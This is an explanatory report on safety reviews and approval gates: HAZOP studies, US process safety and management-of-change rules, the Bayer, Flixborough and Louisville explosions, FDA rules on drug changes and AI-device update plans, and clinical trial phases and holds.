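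Suppose that operators slowly feed an ingredient into a reactor, where it reacts and gives off heat. Water cools the reactor through a jacket. The team chooses the pipe that supplies this water and states its intention: to carry ten cubic metres an hour at 15 °C from the start of the feed until the reaction is over. Part of the record for this invented plant might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
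|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops, or a valve sticks shut | The mixture heats up and may run away | High-temperature alarm | Calculate how long the operator has to respond; consider stopping the feed automatically |
| Less flow | Scale narrows the pipe | The control valve opens wider, so the temperature looks normal until the valve can open no further | None | Consider a low-flow alarm |
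| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The mixture cools, the reaction slows and unreacted ingredient accumulates | None | Determine the lowest safe temperature; consider stopping the feed below it |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the water main fails | Water drains out of the jacket | Non-return valve | Check who tests the valve, and how often |
| Other than water | Steam, which warms the same jacket before the reaction, leaks past its valve | The jacket heats the mixture | Operating instructions | Consider a second steam valve |

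A designer could easily overlook the third line, because extra cooling sounds safe. Suppose the complete reaction would warm the mixture by 150 °C. If cooling fails at 60 °C with 20% of the reaction still to come, the mixture would reach 60 + 0.2 × 150 = 90 °C. If it fails at 40 °C with 60% still to come, the mixture would reach 40 + 0.6 × 150 = 130 °C.

For batch processes, Crawley adds guide words about time and order, such as "too late" and "wrong order". Pilkington finds HAZOP cumbersome for such processes and often prefers to go through the operating instructions and ask "what if?" at each step.

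The method is slow. Crawley allows two to three hours for each pump, vessel or heat exchanger, and advises no more than six hours a day because the work is tiring. Only about 20% of the points raised need action. The team should record each problem and move on, since solving it in the meeting takes too long and distracts people from looking for other problems.

Somebody must then decide how much protection each problem deserves. Lihou has the team rate the severity of the consequences from 0 to 4, and sets a target for how often they may occur:

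maximum frequency = once in 10^S years

where S is the severity. A consequence of severity 3 may therefore occur at most once in 1,000 years. But the ratings depend on the industry. In Lihou's tables, the death of one employee has severity 3 on an offshore platform and severity 4 in a waterworks, so the waterworks has to meet a target ten times as strict. The formula makes the decision consistent within a company, but people still have to choose what level of risk to accept.

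A HAZOP team cannot change the design or stop the project. It passes its actions to their owners, and about half the team should return to review any resulting changes. Crawley considers the study complete only when the client has agreed every action and the team has reviewed every change. The HAZOP therefore works as a safety gate only if a manager will hold up construction while actions are still open.

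### How companies weaken the studies

Peeling, who works at the process consultancy Britest, says that Studies 2 to 5 are still in use, though often under other names. Study 1 has a reputation as form-filling. But ICI's guide meant it to make sure that the team understood the project, the process and the materials well enough to assess them, and to agree which further studies the project needed. A form is a poor test of that understanding, because people can fill in every box without noticing what they don't know.

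Schedule pressure harms the HAZOP more. Pilkington often sees teams hold it before the design is ready. It is also usually one of the last tasks in front-end engineering, and the contractor may owe a penalty for finishing that phase late. When the project falls behind, the team makes up time by holding longer sessions, just when it most needs to think clearly. Pilkington recalls engineers who could not solve a problem and decided to "leave it until the HAZOP", but the HAZOP team could only return it to them as a recommendation.

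Peeling recalled that companies often skip Study 6, and the next project may then repeat the same mistakes. These are the impressions of two experienced engineers, neither of whom counted how often companies skip or rush a study.

### What US law requires

In 1984, a release of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, then began developing a standard for process safety management, which it issued in 1992 as 29 CFR 1910.119. The requirements below come from the government's online text of the standard, the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, as of August 2026.

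The employer must first compile written information about the process, including the chemicals' thermal stability, the effects of mixing them by accident, and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations, and include someone who knows the process and someone who knows the chosen method. Permitted methods include HAZOP, checklists and "what if" questions. The team has to consider earlier incidents, human factors and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations "in a timely manner", record how it did so, and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

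The pre-startup safety review is closer to a gate. Before hazardous chemicals enter a new plant, the employer must confirm that the builders followed the design, that adequate operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, and that operators have completed their training. The employer must also have resolved or implemented the recommendations of the hazard analysis. If a plant is already running, the employer can keep operating it while working through recommendations. A modified plant needs the review if the change is significant enough to alter the written process safety information.

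The standard specifies the evidence in some detail but includes much less about refusing a start-up. The employer doesn't have to send either review to OSHA for approval, and the standard doesn't name anyone in the company who must agree to the start-up. It also sets no maximum level of risk.

### The start-up gate at Bayer CropScience

Bayer CropScience held both reviews at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, before an explosion there on 28 August 2008. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes the accident in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

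The vessel that exploded, a 4,500-gallon residue treater, was meant to destroy leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. Operators were supposed to put clean solvent in the vessel, circulate it and heat it to 135 °C before they fed in any waste. In hot solvent the methomyl decomposed about as fast as it arrived, but in a cold vessel it would accumulate. Interlocks, automatic devices that block an unsafe action, kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

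Bayer's team rushed its 2005 hazard analysis, a HAZOP. It covered 37 sections of the unit in 12 days of about six hours each, or just under two hours per section for a complex process, and most of the operators on the team attended for only a few hours. The team assumed that the interlocks would always be working, but some operators bypassed the temperature interlock during start-up because the heater could reach only about 130 °C. They relied on heat from the decomposing methomyl to raise the temperature the last few degrees. The team noticed that operators could alter the control program and alarm settings without authorisation, but it made no recommendation about access.

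In 2008 Bayer shut down the unit to install a new control system and replace the residue treater. On the eight-page checklist for the pre-startup safety review, the reviewers marked the operating procedures for the change as adequate, although these were an unfinished draft that left out how to operate the new control system. They also marked equipment checks as complete when one valve was missing and another was broken. They answered that the start-up would not have enough technical support and named two people to deal with it, but they set no date, and the unit started up without that support.

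Stocks of methomyl were running low and demand for the finished pesticide had risen, though management had set no deadline. The operators struggled with an unfamiliar control system and faulty equipment, and many key staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week. The operators skipped the run with clean solvent. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel with the temperature interlock bypassed. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. Because of problems earlier in the process, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22% or so. Laboratory samples had shown that something was wrong, but nobody in the control room had reviewed the results.

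The vessel exploded at 10:33 that evening and killed two employees who had gone to find out why the pressure was rising. The county advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. About 70 feet away, debris hit the steel shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, but did not damage the tank.

The CSB listed Bayer's failure to carry out a proper pre-startup review first among the causes. The law already required the review to cover procedures, training and equipment, all of which were deficient, so the legal requirements were not at fault. But the reviewers could pass the plant by ticking boxes, and staff told the CSB that the review had not directly involved operators, who might have objected. Half a century earlier, Thomas Hedley's safety department had inspected each plant itself as "an over-riding check on the work of others".

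Bayer also had trouble following up on its hazard analyses. OSHA cited it in 2005 for failing to track their recommendations, and two years later the plant's own audit found that it still was not tracking them properly for this unit.

### Chemicals outside the rules

T2's process fell into a gap in the rules that the CSB had studied in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), five years before the explosion. The study covered 167 serious reactive accidents, of which 48 killed a total of 108 people and nearly 50 affected the public. Over half involved chemicals covered by neither OSHA's standard nor the similar Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, which protects the public and the environment.

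OSHA's list had 137 chemicals, but only 38 were included because they are highly reactive. OSHA chose these 38 because they were rated 3 or 4 on a 0-to-4 instability scale that the National Fire Protection Association had made to help emergency crews. Only 10% of the accidents in the CSB's collection involved chemicals with those ratings. About 60% involved chemicals that had no rating or were rated 0, which means normally stable. The EPA did not use reactivity to choose its chemicals.

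A longer list of chemicals would help only a little, because whether a chemical reacts dangerously depends on temperature, quantity, impurities and what else is in the vessel. More than a third of the accidents happened when incompatible chemicals came into contact. The CSB therefore asked OSHA to cover combinations of chemicals and process conditions. It also asked that hazard analyses explicitly examine reactive hazards, including how much heat and gas a reaction produces and how fast.

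Over 90% of the accidents involved hazards already described in published literature, so companies could have found out about most of these dangers. The CSB had information about causes for only a fifth of the accidents, or about 33. More than 60% of those involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards, but that percentage is uncertain because the CSB had information on so few of the accidents.

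The gap has persisted. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that a year after the study, CSB chairman Carolyn Merritt said the board was investigating six more reactive accidents and the rules covered none of the processes involved. The consultancy Primatech describes a later CSB investigation of an explosion at the company Optima, whose drying process also fell outside both rules. The CSB again blamed the reliance on fixed lists. In August 2026, OSHA's standard still used a fixed list, together with a general category for large quantities of flammable gases and liquids.

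### Do process safety rules reduce accidents?

On its *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* page, OSHA describes its process safety standard as effective but acknowledges that major accidents have continued. The evidence that the standard has an effect is weak.

EHS Today's *Process Safety* quotes a 1998 report in which the insurance consultancy J&H Marsh & McLennan found a "sharp drop" from 1992 to 1996 in the number and cost of large property losses in the oil and chemical industries. The consultancy thought that process safety programmes had very likely contributed. But much of the drop may have come before employers finished the hazard analyses that OSHA's standard required, since they had until May 1994 to complete the first quarter of them and until May 1997 to complete the last. The report also had no comparison group, and property losses are an imperfect guide to deaths and injuries.

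Larger data sets have other problems. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* uses the accident histories that about 15,000 American facilities had to file under the EPA's rule, covering roughly mid-1994 to mid-2000. Researchers can use these data to look for features of a facility that go with more frequent or more serious accidents. But the rule applied to all the facilities, so the data do not show how similar facilities would have fared without it. South Korea introduced process safety management in 1996, and *Evaluating the Efficiency of the Process Safety Management System* (2023) compares 130 accidents there with the official grades that companies received for their safety systems. This sample includes only accidents, and estimating how much the system reduces the risk would also require data on plants that had none.

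The 167 accidents the CSB studied also don't show whether processes covered by the rules were safer. Over half involved chemicals the rules didn't cover, but nobody knows what share of all reactive processes was also uncovered. If that share was at least as large, the covered processes were no safer than the others.

The staggered deadlines of the 1990s meant that some plants completed their analyses years before others, but comparing the two groups would be a poor test of whether the analyses reduced accidents. OSHA told employers to set the order partly by how hazardous each process was and how many workers it could affect, so the early plants were probably more dangerous to begin with. A researcher would also have needed reliable accident counts, and in 2002 the CSB found that neither OSHA nor the EPA collected the data needed to track trends in reactive accidents.

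## What must happen before a running plant or an approved product is changed?

A hazard study describes a plant as it was when the team met. Once the plant is running, its staff replace parts, raise output and rewrite instructions, and any of these can make the study out of date. Management of change is the rule that somebody must review and authorise a change to a running process before anyone makes it. In *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the US standard, OSHA calls this one of the most important parts of process safety, because many of the accidents it had reviewed followed a change, and gives the explosion at Flixborough as an example.

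### The bypass at Flixborough

Nypro made a raw material for nylon at Flixborough, in the east of England. In one section of the works, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six large reactors at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre (kg/cm²), or nearly nine atmospheres. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid ran downhill from one to the next. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official inquiry's report, describes what Nypro's staff did when one of the reactors cracked.

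On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5, and the next morning they saw that the crack was about six feet long. Managers and engineers met and decided to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a pipe and start up again. Only one of them was seriously concerned about restarting before they knew the cause of the crack and had inspected the other five reactors. They all regarded the connection as a routine plumbing job, and nobody noticed that the two ends of the pipe would be at different heights.

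The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and Nypro had not yet filled the post. A colleague with an electrical background was coordinating the department, which had no professionally qualified mechanical engineer left. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers. Staff could have called a senior engineer connected with the National Coal Board, which owned part of Nypro, but nobody did. That engineer told the inquiry that the plant should have stayed shut until staff had found the cause of the crack.

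The openings in the reactors were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The engineers calculated that this was wide enough for the flow, and that a straight pipe would withstand the working pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so they welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg to make the bypass. They bolted each end to bellows, flexible sections that let the pipework expand. The pressure pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. Because the two ends were out of line, this force tended to twist the assembly and push the bellows sideways, which bellows are not built to withstand.

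Nobody calculated these forces or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which stated clearly that two bellows must not be out of line unless the pipe has proper support. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. The bypass rested on scaffold poles that were strong enough to hold it during assembly but not in operation. One engineer had sketched a better support, but nobody built it.

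The staff then filled the plant with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² and looked for leaks. This did not test the strength of the bypass. The British Standard called for a test at 1.3 times the design pressure, which would have been 11.4 kg/cm² even if the working pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² were used as the design pressure. The inquiry concluded that a proper test would almost certainly have broken the bypass. According to The Chemical Engineer (2024), calculations showed that the bellows were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar (about 10.5 kg/cm²). The safety valves could not protect the bypass either, because they opened at 11 kg/cm².

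The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April, and the bypass worked without trouble for two months. At the end of May, Nypro shut the plant down to repair another leak. On Saturday 1 June, while operators were bringing it back to working temperature, the bypass failed. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded at about 4:53 p.m. with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. On an ordinary working day, many more people would have been on the site.

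The explosion also destroyed the records of the last shift, so the inquiry could not establish the final pressure. Some experts argued that a smaller pipe had burst first, but the inquiry rejected this theory because it required a long chain of improbable events.

The inquiry thought that Nypro's staff were so keen to resume production that they overlooked the engineering problem. It did not think that anyone had knowingly taken a risk. It believed, but was not certain, that the staff would have recognised at least some of the faults if the plant had stayed shut for several more days. It recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant.

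### The five points in the US rule

OSHA's management of change rule, paragraph (l) of its process safety standard, requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process (eCFR). OSHA's first draft of the rule did not mention operating procedures. The agency added them after the company Air Products and Chemicals argued that new instructions should get the same scrutiny as new piping.

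Before any change, the employer's procedures must make sure that somebody has addressed five points:

1. **The technical basis.** This is the reason for the change and the engineering behind it. At Flixborough, it would have included a calculation of the forces on a bent pipe.
2. **The effect on safety and health.** Somebody has to work out what could go wrong in the changed process. The rule does not prescribe a method, so the review may be anything from a short checklist to a HAZOP.
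3. **Changes to operating procedures.** A new catalyst, for example, may require a lower temperature limit or a slower feed.
4. **The time period.** The employer has to consider how long the change needs to last, which matters most if it is temporary.
5. **Authorisation.** The procedures must cover who has to approve the change.

Before the changed part of the process starts up, the employer must also inform and train everyone whose work the change affects. Several companies wanted OSHA to limit this duty to operators. OSHA refused, because maintenance workers or contractors who have not heard about a change may cause an accident by working as they always have. If the change affects the written safety information or the operating procedures, the employer must update them. If the modified plant needs a pre-startup safety review, the employer must confirm during the review that it has met these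 requirements.

The weak point of this safety gate is the authorisation. As with the pre-startup review, the company makes the decision itself, so a production manager who wants a change in order to meet a target may also be the person who authorises it. The rule also doesn't state how good the technical basis has to be. Nypro's engineers had done two calculations, which were correct but incomplete, and could have entered them on a form as the technical basis.

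### Replacements, temporary changes and empty posts

The rule exempts a replacement in kind, meaning one that satisfies the design specification. The oil company Exxon suggested this definition and pointed out that the new part doesn't have to be the same brand and model. Without such an exemption, a plant would have to review every new bolt, and its staff would probably stop taking the reviews seriously.

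The exemption for replacements in kind works only if the specification is complete. Suppose the specification for a pump seal gives the size but not the material. A worker could fit a seal of the right size made of a rubber that the solvent slowly dissolves, and nobody would review it because it meets the specification. A worker who is sure that a job is routine may also never open the change procedure. The bypass at Flixborough replaced a reactor with a pipe, which was clearly not a replacement in kind, but the people at the meeting thought of it as routine.

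Temporary changes need review too. An arrangement that is acceptable for three days, with somebody watching it, may be dangerous after three months. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), a guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, mentions hoses used in place of fixed pipes as a temporary measure. It advises companies to look closely at temporary changes they have extended and to ask whether the underlying problem needs a permanent solution.

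The US rule does not list changes of staff, so a company that leaves a post empty may not have to review anything. Yet the vacancy at Nypro probably mattered as much as the pipe. The inquiry thought that a qualified works engineer with enough authority would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack before restarting. It recommended special care with any decision that the holder of a vacant post would normally make or advise on. The IChemE Safety Centre now includes changes of personnel in its definition of management of change. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* lists, as industry good practice, that staff must know the hazards of their work and be able to judge whether the risks are acceptable. Nypro's staff did not know enough to do that for the bypass, and filling in a form would not have changed this.

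### A copied reactor in Louisville

In November 2024, a reactor exploded at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel colouring for food by heating sugar syrup with other ingredients. According to the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), people at the plant had learned about the hazard 12 years earlier, but those who installed the reactor did not know about it.

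An explosion had already killed a worker there in 2003, when the plant belonged to D.D. Williamson. The company adopted a management of change policy in 2006 and held a HAZOP in 2008. The HAZOP team recommended measuring the heat that two of the ingredients, ammonium bisulfite and ammonia, produce together. The EPA, which had taken action against the company after the explosion, required it to carry out the recommendation. In 2012 D.D. Williamson tested the recipe for Product 034, which contained both ingredients. The mixture heated sharply in a closed container and gave off gas, which raised the pressure.

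A consultant advised the company to fit larger pressure relief valves to the reactors that made this product. In 2013 the company replaced the valves on Reactors 3 and 4, enlarging the opening from 4.2 to 10.3 square inches. But it didn't investigate which ingredient was responsible. It assumed that only Product 034 could react in this way and tested none of its other recipes. After the 2024 explosion, the CSB found that sugar alone behaved similarly, and the plant used sugar in all its caramel colourings.

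The change review for Reactor 3 included an action to update the HAZOP, but the form's boxes for the action taken and the date of completion are empty. The company did not review the change for Reactor 4. It also never did another hazard analysis of its four reactors, although its manual required it to evaluate hazards every year.

In 2021 D.D. Williamson installed two more reactors, built in 1978, from a plant it had closed in California. Nobody on the design team had been involved in the 2012 tests, and the team did not know that the plant's existing relief valves differed in size. The team based the new relief systems on Reactor 2, which had the smaller valve, because the new reactors were about the same size and would make the same types of product. In its change review, the company noted that the project needed a hazard analysis, but it later decided to go without one because the design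 copied Reactor 2. Givaudan bought the company later that year.

This reasoning is close to the idea of a replacement in kind, and it fails for a similar reason. The plant had no record of how the relief valve for Reactor 2 was chosen. Nobody could show that the valve was large enough for the original, so copying it proved nothing about the new reactor. The IChemE Safety Centre also warns against copying a HAZOP from one "identical" unit to another, because units operate differently once installed.

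Even copying Reactor 3 would not have been enough. A study for the CSB found that Reactor 6 needed a relief valve opening of at least 16.7 square inches, four times as large as the one it had and 1.6 times as large as the one on Reactor 3. The designers therefore needed a new calculation as well as the old test results. The study also found that a simple change would have saved the reactor, which was to leave out the relief valve and rely on the four-inch rupture disk in front of it.

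On 12 November 2024, operators were making Product 484 in Reactor 6. The plant had made this product since at least 2012 without testing how its ingredients reacted. The sugar begins to decompose above 267 °F (131 °C), and the recipe called for 300 °F (149 °C). Normally, escaping water vapour helped cool the reactor. At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve closed, for reasons the CSB could not establish, and it stayed closed when the control system tried to open it. The emergency relief system opened as designed at 2:54 p.m. but could not release the gas fast enough. Three minutes later, the reactor burst. The last recorded pressure was 237 pounds per square inch, more than three times the permitted maximum. The blast brought down the control room 40 feet away, killing two employees. It also seriously injured three others.

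The plant was outside both OSHA's process safety standard and the EPA's rule, so only company policy required it to review changes. The CSB believes the legal requirements would have given the designers better opportunities to discover the hazard. That is plausible, but the requirements would not have guaranteed it, since Bayer's plant was covered and still started up with unfinished procedures. The CSB also notes that nobody at Louisville was responsible for making sure staff followed the safety policies, and that the company largely stopped applying them after government oversight ended. But some of the lapses came earlier. The company enlarged the valve on Reactor 4 without a review in 2013, before the EPA closed its case in 2015.

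### Small changes and the Delta HAZOP

The company at Louisville held a change review and then disregarded the recommendations. Many other changes never reach a reviewer, and some look harmless when reviewed one at a time. Suppose a plant increases its batch size by 3% and a reviewer finds no problem. If the plant does this ten times, its batches will be 34% larger (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Each reviewer may have been right about the 3%, but nobody will have reviewed the total increase, which is about the same as the one T2 made in a single step without any recorded analysis.

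OSHA requires the hazard analysis to be updated every five years, which is meant to catch such differences between the analysis and the plant. But repeating the HAZOP is not a very good way to find them. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, a repeated HAZOP tends to produce fewer important findings after two or three rounds. The team works from the design and the same guide words, and design drawings don't show gradual wear. Chemical Processing's *Take The Right Steps With Hazard Assessments* gives the example of an automatic shutdown system that activates more often because of a subtle change in the equipment, which a traditional HAZOP would not detect as a change.

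ExxonMobil introduced an alternative, the Delta HAZOP, in which the team looks for evidence of what has changed since the last study. It uses a checklist instead of guide words. Trish Kerin, as director of the IChemE Safety Centre, said in Operations Engineer's *What's up with HAZOPs?* that the method also takes a broader view of how the parts of a plant affect each other.

The team first collects records of authorised changes, incidents, near misses and equipment failures. It also looks for changes that bypassed the review procedure, and for differences in staffing, the use of nearby buildings and the local climate. It then compares these findings with the assumptions in the earlier HAZOP.

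In one of the centre's examples, the earlier team assumed that a safety device would have to act no more than once a year, but the records show that it acts once a month. To see why this matters, suppose that the device fails one time in 100. The assumed rate of dangerous failures was

1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years.

The actual rate is

12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year, or about one in eight years.

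The device is as reliable as before, and nobody has modified the plant, but the danger is 12 times as great.

A Delta HAZOP depends on good records. The centre recommends it only for plants that have had at least one thorough HAZOP while in operation and have suffered no significant incident since. The company should also have dealt with the serious findings of that study and kept its drawings up to date. The method would not have suited Louisville, where staff had failed to record important changes. The centre claims only that the method may reveal greater risks than a repeated HAZOP would. ExxonMobil helped produce the guide, so an independent comparison of the two methods on the same plants would be more convincing.

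### Changes to an approved drug

A drug company has less freedom than a chemical plant to judge its own changes. The FDA approves a drug based on evidence about a product made in a certain way, and a new ingredient or production method may result in a different product. Under the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the company must notify the FDA of every change to the conditions in its approved application, except variations the application already allows.

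FDA's 2004 rule *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* requires a company to first assess how a manufacturing change affects the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency, as far as these bear on its safety or effectiveness. The rule also classifies changes by whether their potential to harm the product is substantial, moderate or minimal. For the first two classes, the company sends the FDA a supplement to its application.

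| Potential for harm | What the company sends | When it may distribute the changed product |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Supplement for prior approval | After the FDA approves the change |
| Moderate | Supplement with 30 days' notice | At least 30 days after the FDA receives it, if the agency does not object |
| Moderate, for certain changes | Supplement for a change already taking effect | When the FDA receives it |
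| Minimal | Entry in the annual report | At once |

*How to File Post-Approval Changes to an NDA or ANDA*, a guide by the consultancy ProPharma, gives examples of the strictest and most lenient requirements. A company generally needs prior approval to change a drug's formula, even if it changes only an inactive ingredient. But if it removes or reduces an ingredient that affects only the colour, it may report the change in its annual report.

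Only the first class is a full safety gate, because the company has to wait for the FDA to agree. With an annual report, the FDA may learn of a change months after patients have started taking the new version. Sorting changes into classes leaves the agency more time for the more dangerous ones, but it relies on the company to classify each change correctly. The company at Louisville could easily have described its copied reactor as a minor change.

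The FDA has some power to reverse a change that goes wrong. Under the corresponding eCFR regulation for biological products, such as vaccines, the agency may disapprove a supplement after distribution has begun and order the manufacturer to stop distributing the product. The same regulation lets the FDA allow immediate distribution after some changes if the manufacturer shows that it has validated the change by passing the tests in a protocol the agency had already approved.

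### Approving updates to an AI device in advance

The FDA uses a similar approach for medical devices that contain AI. For example, the manufacturer of a device that marks possible fractures on X-rays might want to retrain the software regularly on new images. The manufacturer can describe these updates in advance in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the application for the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one, as Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

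Congress provided for predetermined change control plans in a law of December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents are not legally enforceable. A manufacturer may therefore propose a different kind of plan, but the FDA still has to authorise it.

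The guidance applies to all three of the main routes by which a device reaches the US market, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the three parts of a plan:

1. **The planned modifications.** The maker of the fracture detector might plan to retrain it on images from two more brands of X-ray machine.
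2. **The method for developing, validating and introducing them.** This part covers where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software, and how it will deliver the update to hospitals.
3. **An assessment of their impact.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together.

The second part needs numbers to work as a gate. Suppose the plan requires 95% confidence that the updated software finds at least 90% of fractures. If the software finds 376 of 400 fractures in new test images, or 94%, it passes. If it finds 47 of 50, which is also 94%, it fails because a test that small cannot rule out a true rate below 90%. The plan should set the size of the test as well as the passing score. If an update fails, the manufacturer should keep the old version.

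Small changes can add up in software too. If each new version is allowed to miss one more fracture in 100 than the version before it, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 85%. The FDA recommends comparing each modified version with the original, unmodified device, which makes such a gradual decline easier to see.

A plan covers only the changes it describes. The maker of the fracture detector would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the device to find tumours as well. The agency can tell that this change falls outside the plan because the device has a stated medical purpose. Making that judgement would be harder for updates to a general-purpose model. Advance approval also works only for foreseeable changes. Nypro could hardly have planned to bypass a cracked reactor, and such an urgent repair still needs its own review before the plant restarts.

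## What does each phase of a drug trial establish, and who can stop it?

Engineers can measure a reaction's heat in the laboratory and calculate whether a large reactor will lose it fast enough, but drug developers can't make a comparable calculation for the human body. Tests on animals and cells help them predict what a new drug will do, but developers can find out only by giving it to people. Clinical trials limit the harm from a wrong prediction by starting with a few people and adding more as the evidence improves.

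### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Pregnant women also took it for morning sickness, and it damaged more than 10,000 children in the womb, many of whom had short or missing limbs.

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. At the time, a company only had to show that a drug was safe, and it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete, and later asked about reports of nerve damage. The application was still pending when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961. Kelsey had not known about the birth defects, but her refusal to approve the drug without adequate evidence protected people from a harm that nobody had tested for.

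The protection barely covered trials, because the law set hardly any conditions for testing drugs on people. Merrell had given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States.

Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Researchers generally had to get consent from the people they tested drugs on. The FDA's 1963 regulations divided trials into three phases.

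### From animal tests to the market

eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* contains the current legal definitions of the three phases, including the usual number of people in each. In the table, an ethics board is a committee that protects the people in a trial, and a data monitoring committee is a group independent of the sponsor that sees the results as they accumulate.

| Stage | Question | Usual number of people | Evidence needed to go on | Who can stop it |
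|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Is the drug safe enough to try in people, and at what dose? | None | Toxicity results that support the planned dose | Sponsor |
| Application for human trials | Are the risks of the proposed trial acceptable? | None | Test results, manufacturing data and a trial protocol | FDA, ethics board |
| Phase 1 | What does the body do with the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | 20 to 80 | Enough data to design a sound Phase 2 trial | Sponsor, ethics board, FDA |
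| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred | Preliminary evidence that it works | The same three, sometimes on a data monitoring committee's advice |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand | Substantial evidence that it works, and acceptable safety | The same three, often on a committee's advice |
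| FDA review | May the company sell it, and for what use? | No new patients | The complete record | FDA |
| Phase 4, after approval | What happens in ordinary use? | No fixed number | Continuing reports and any studies the FDA has required | Sponsor, ethics board or FDA can stop a study; sponsor or FDA can withdraw the drug |

US law makes the sponsor wait for the FDA only twice in this sequence, for a 30-day review before the first trial and for approval before sale. Once the first application is in effect, the sponsor can start another trial as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and an ethics board has approved it. The sponsor therefore largely decides for itself whether the results of Phase 1 justify Phase 2.

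Before Phase 3, the sponsor can ask the FDA for an optional meeting to consider whether it is safe to proceed and whether the planned trials are adequate. If both sides agree on a plan and the sponsor follows it, the FDA will presume that the design is good enough for approval unless an important scientific development requires otherwise (eCFR).

The FDA is trying to shorten the first stages. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposed that sponsors work with research institutions and submit the first application in parts. The agency hopes that better applications will lead to fewer holds. The pilot programme formally started on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The agency also told companies that they had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and that submitting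 only the required data could save them 6 to 12 months.

### Who can stop a trial?

The sponsor has the first duty to act. If it determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the trials concerned as soon as possible, and within five working days of deciding to end them. It must also tell the FDA, the ethics boards and everyone who has run a trial of the drug. The rule's weakness is that the five days start only when the sponsor makes that decision.

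An ethics board can suspend or end its approval of a trial if researchers break the board's requirements or if the trial has led to unexpected serious harm. According to FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting*, the board must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the FDA.

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, an inactive copy. A data monitoring committee is often the only group that can compare the two sets of results while the trial is running, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. But the sponsor convenes the committee, which can only recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains. Federal rules require a committee only for certain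 emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

The FDA can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold, which a division director can do by telephone. During a hold, the sponsor may not recruit new patients, and those already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The agency can hold a Phase 1 trial if the risk is unreasonable, the investigators are unqualified, or it lacks the information to judge the risk. It can also hold a Phase 2 or 3 trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its aims, since patients would be taking a risk for nothing.

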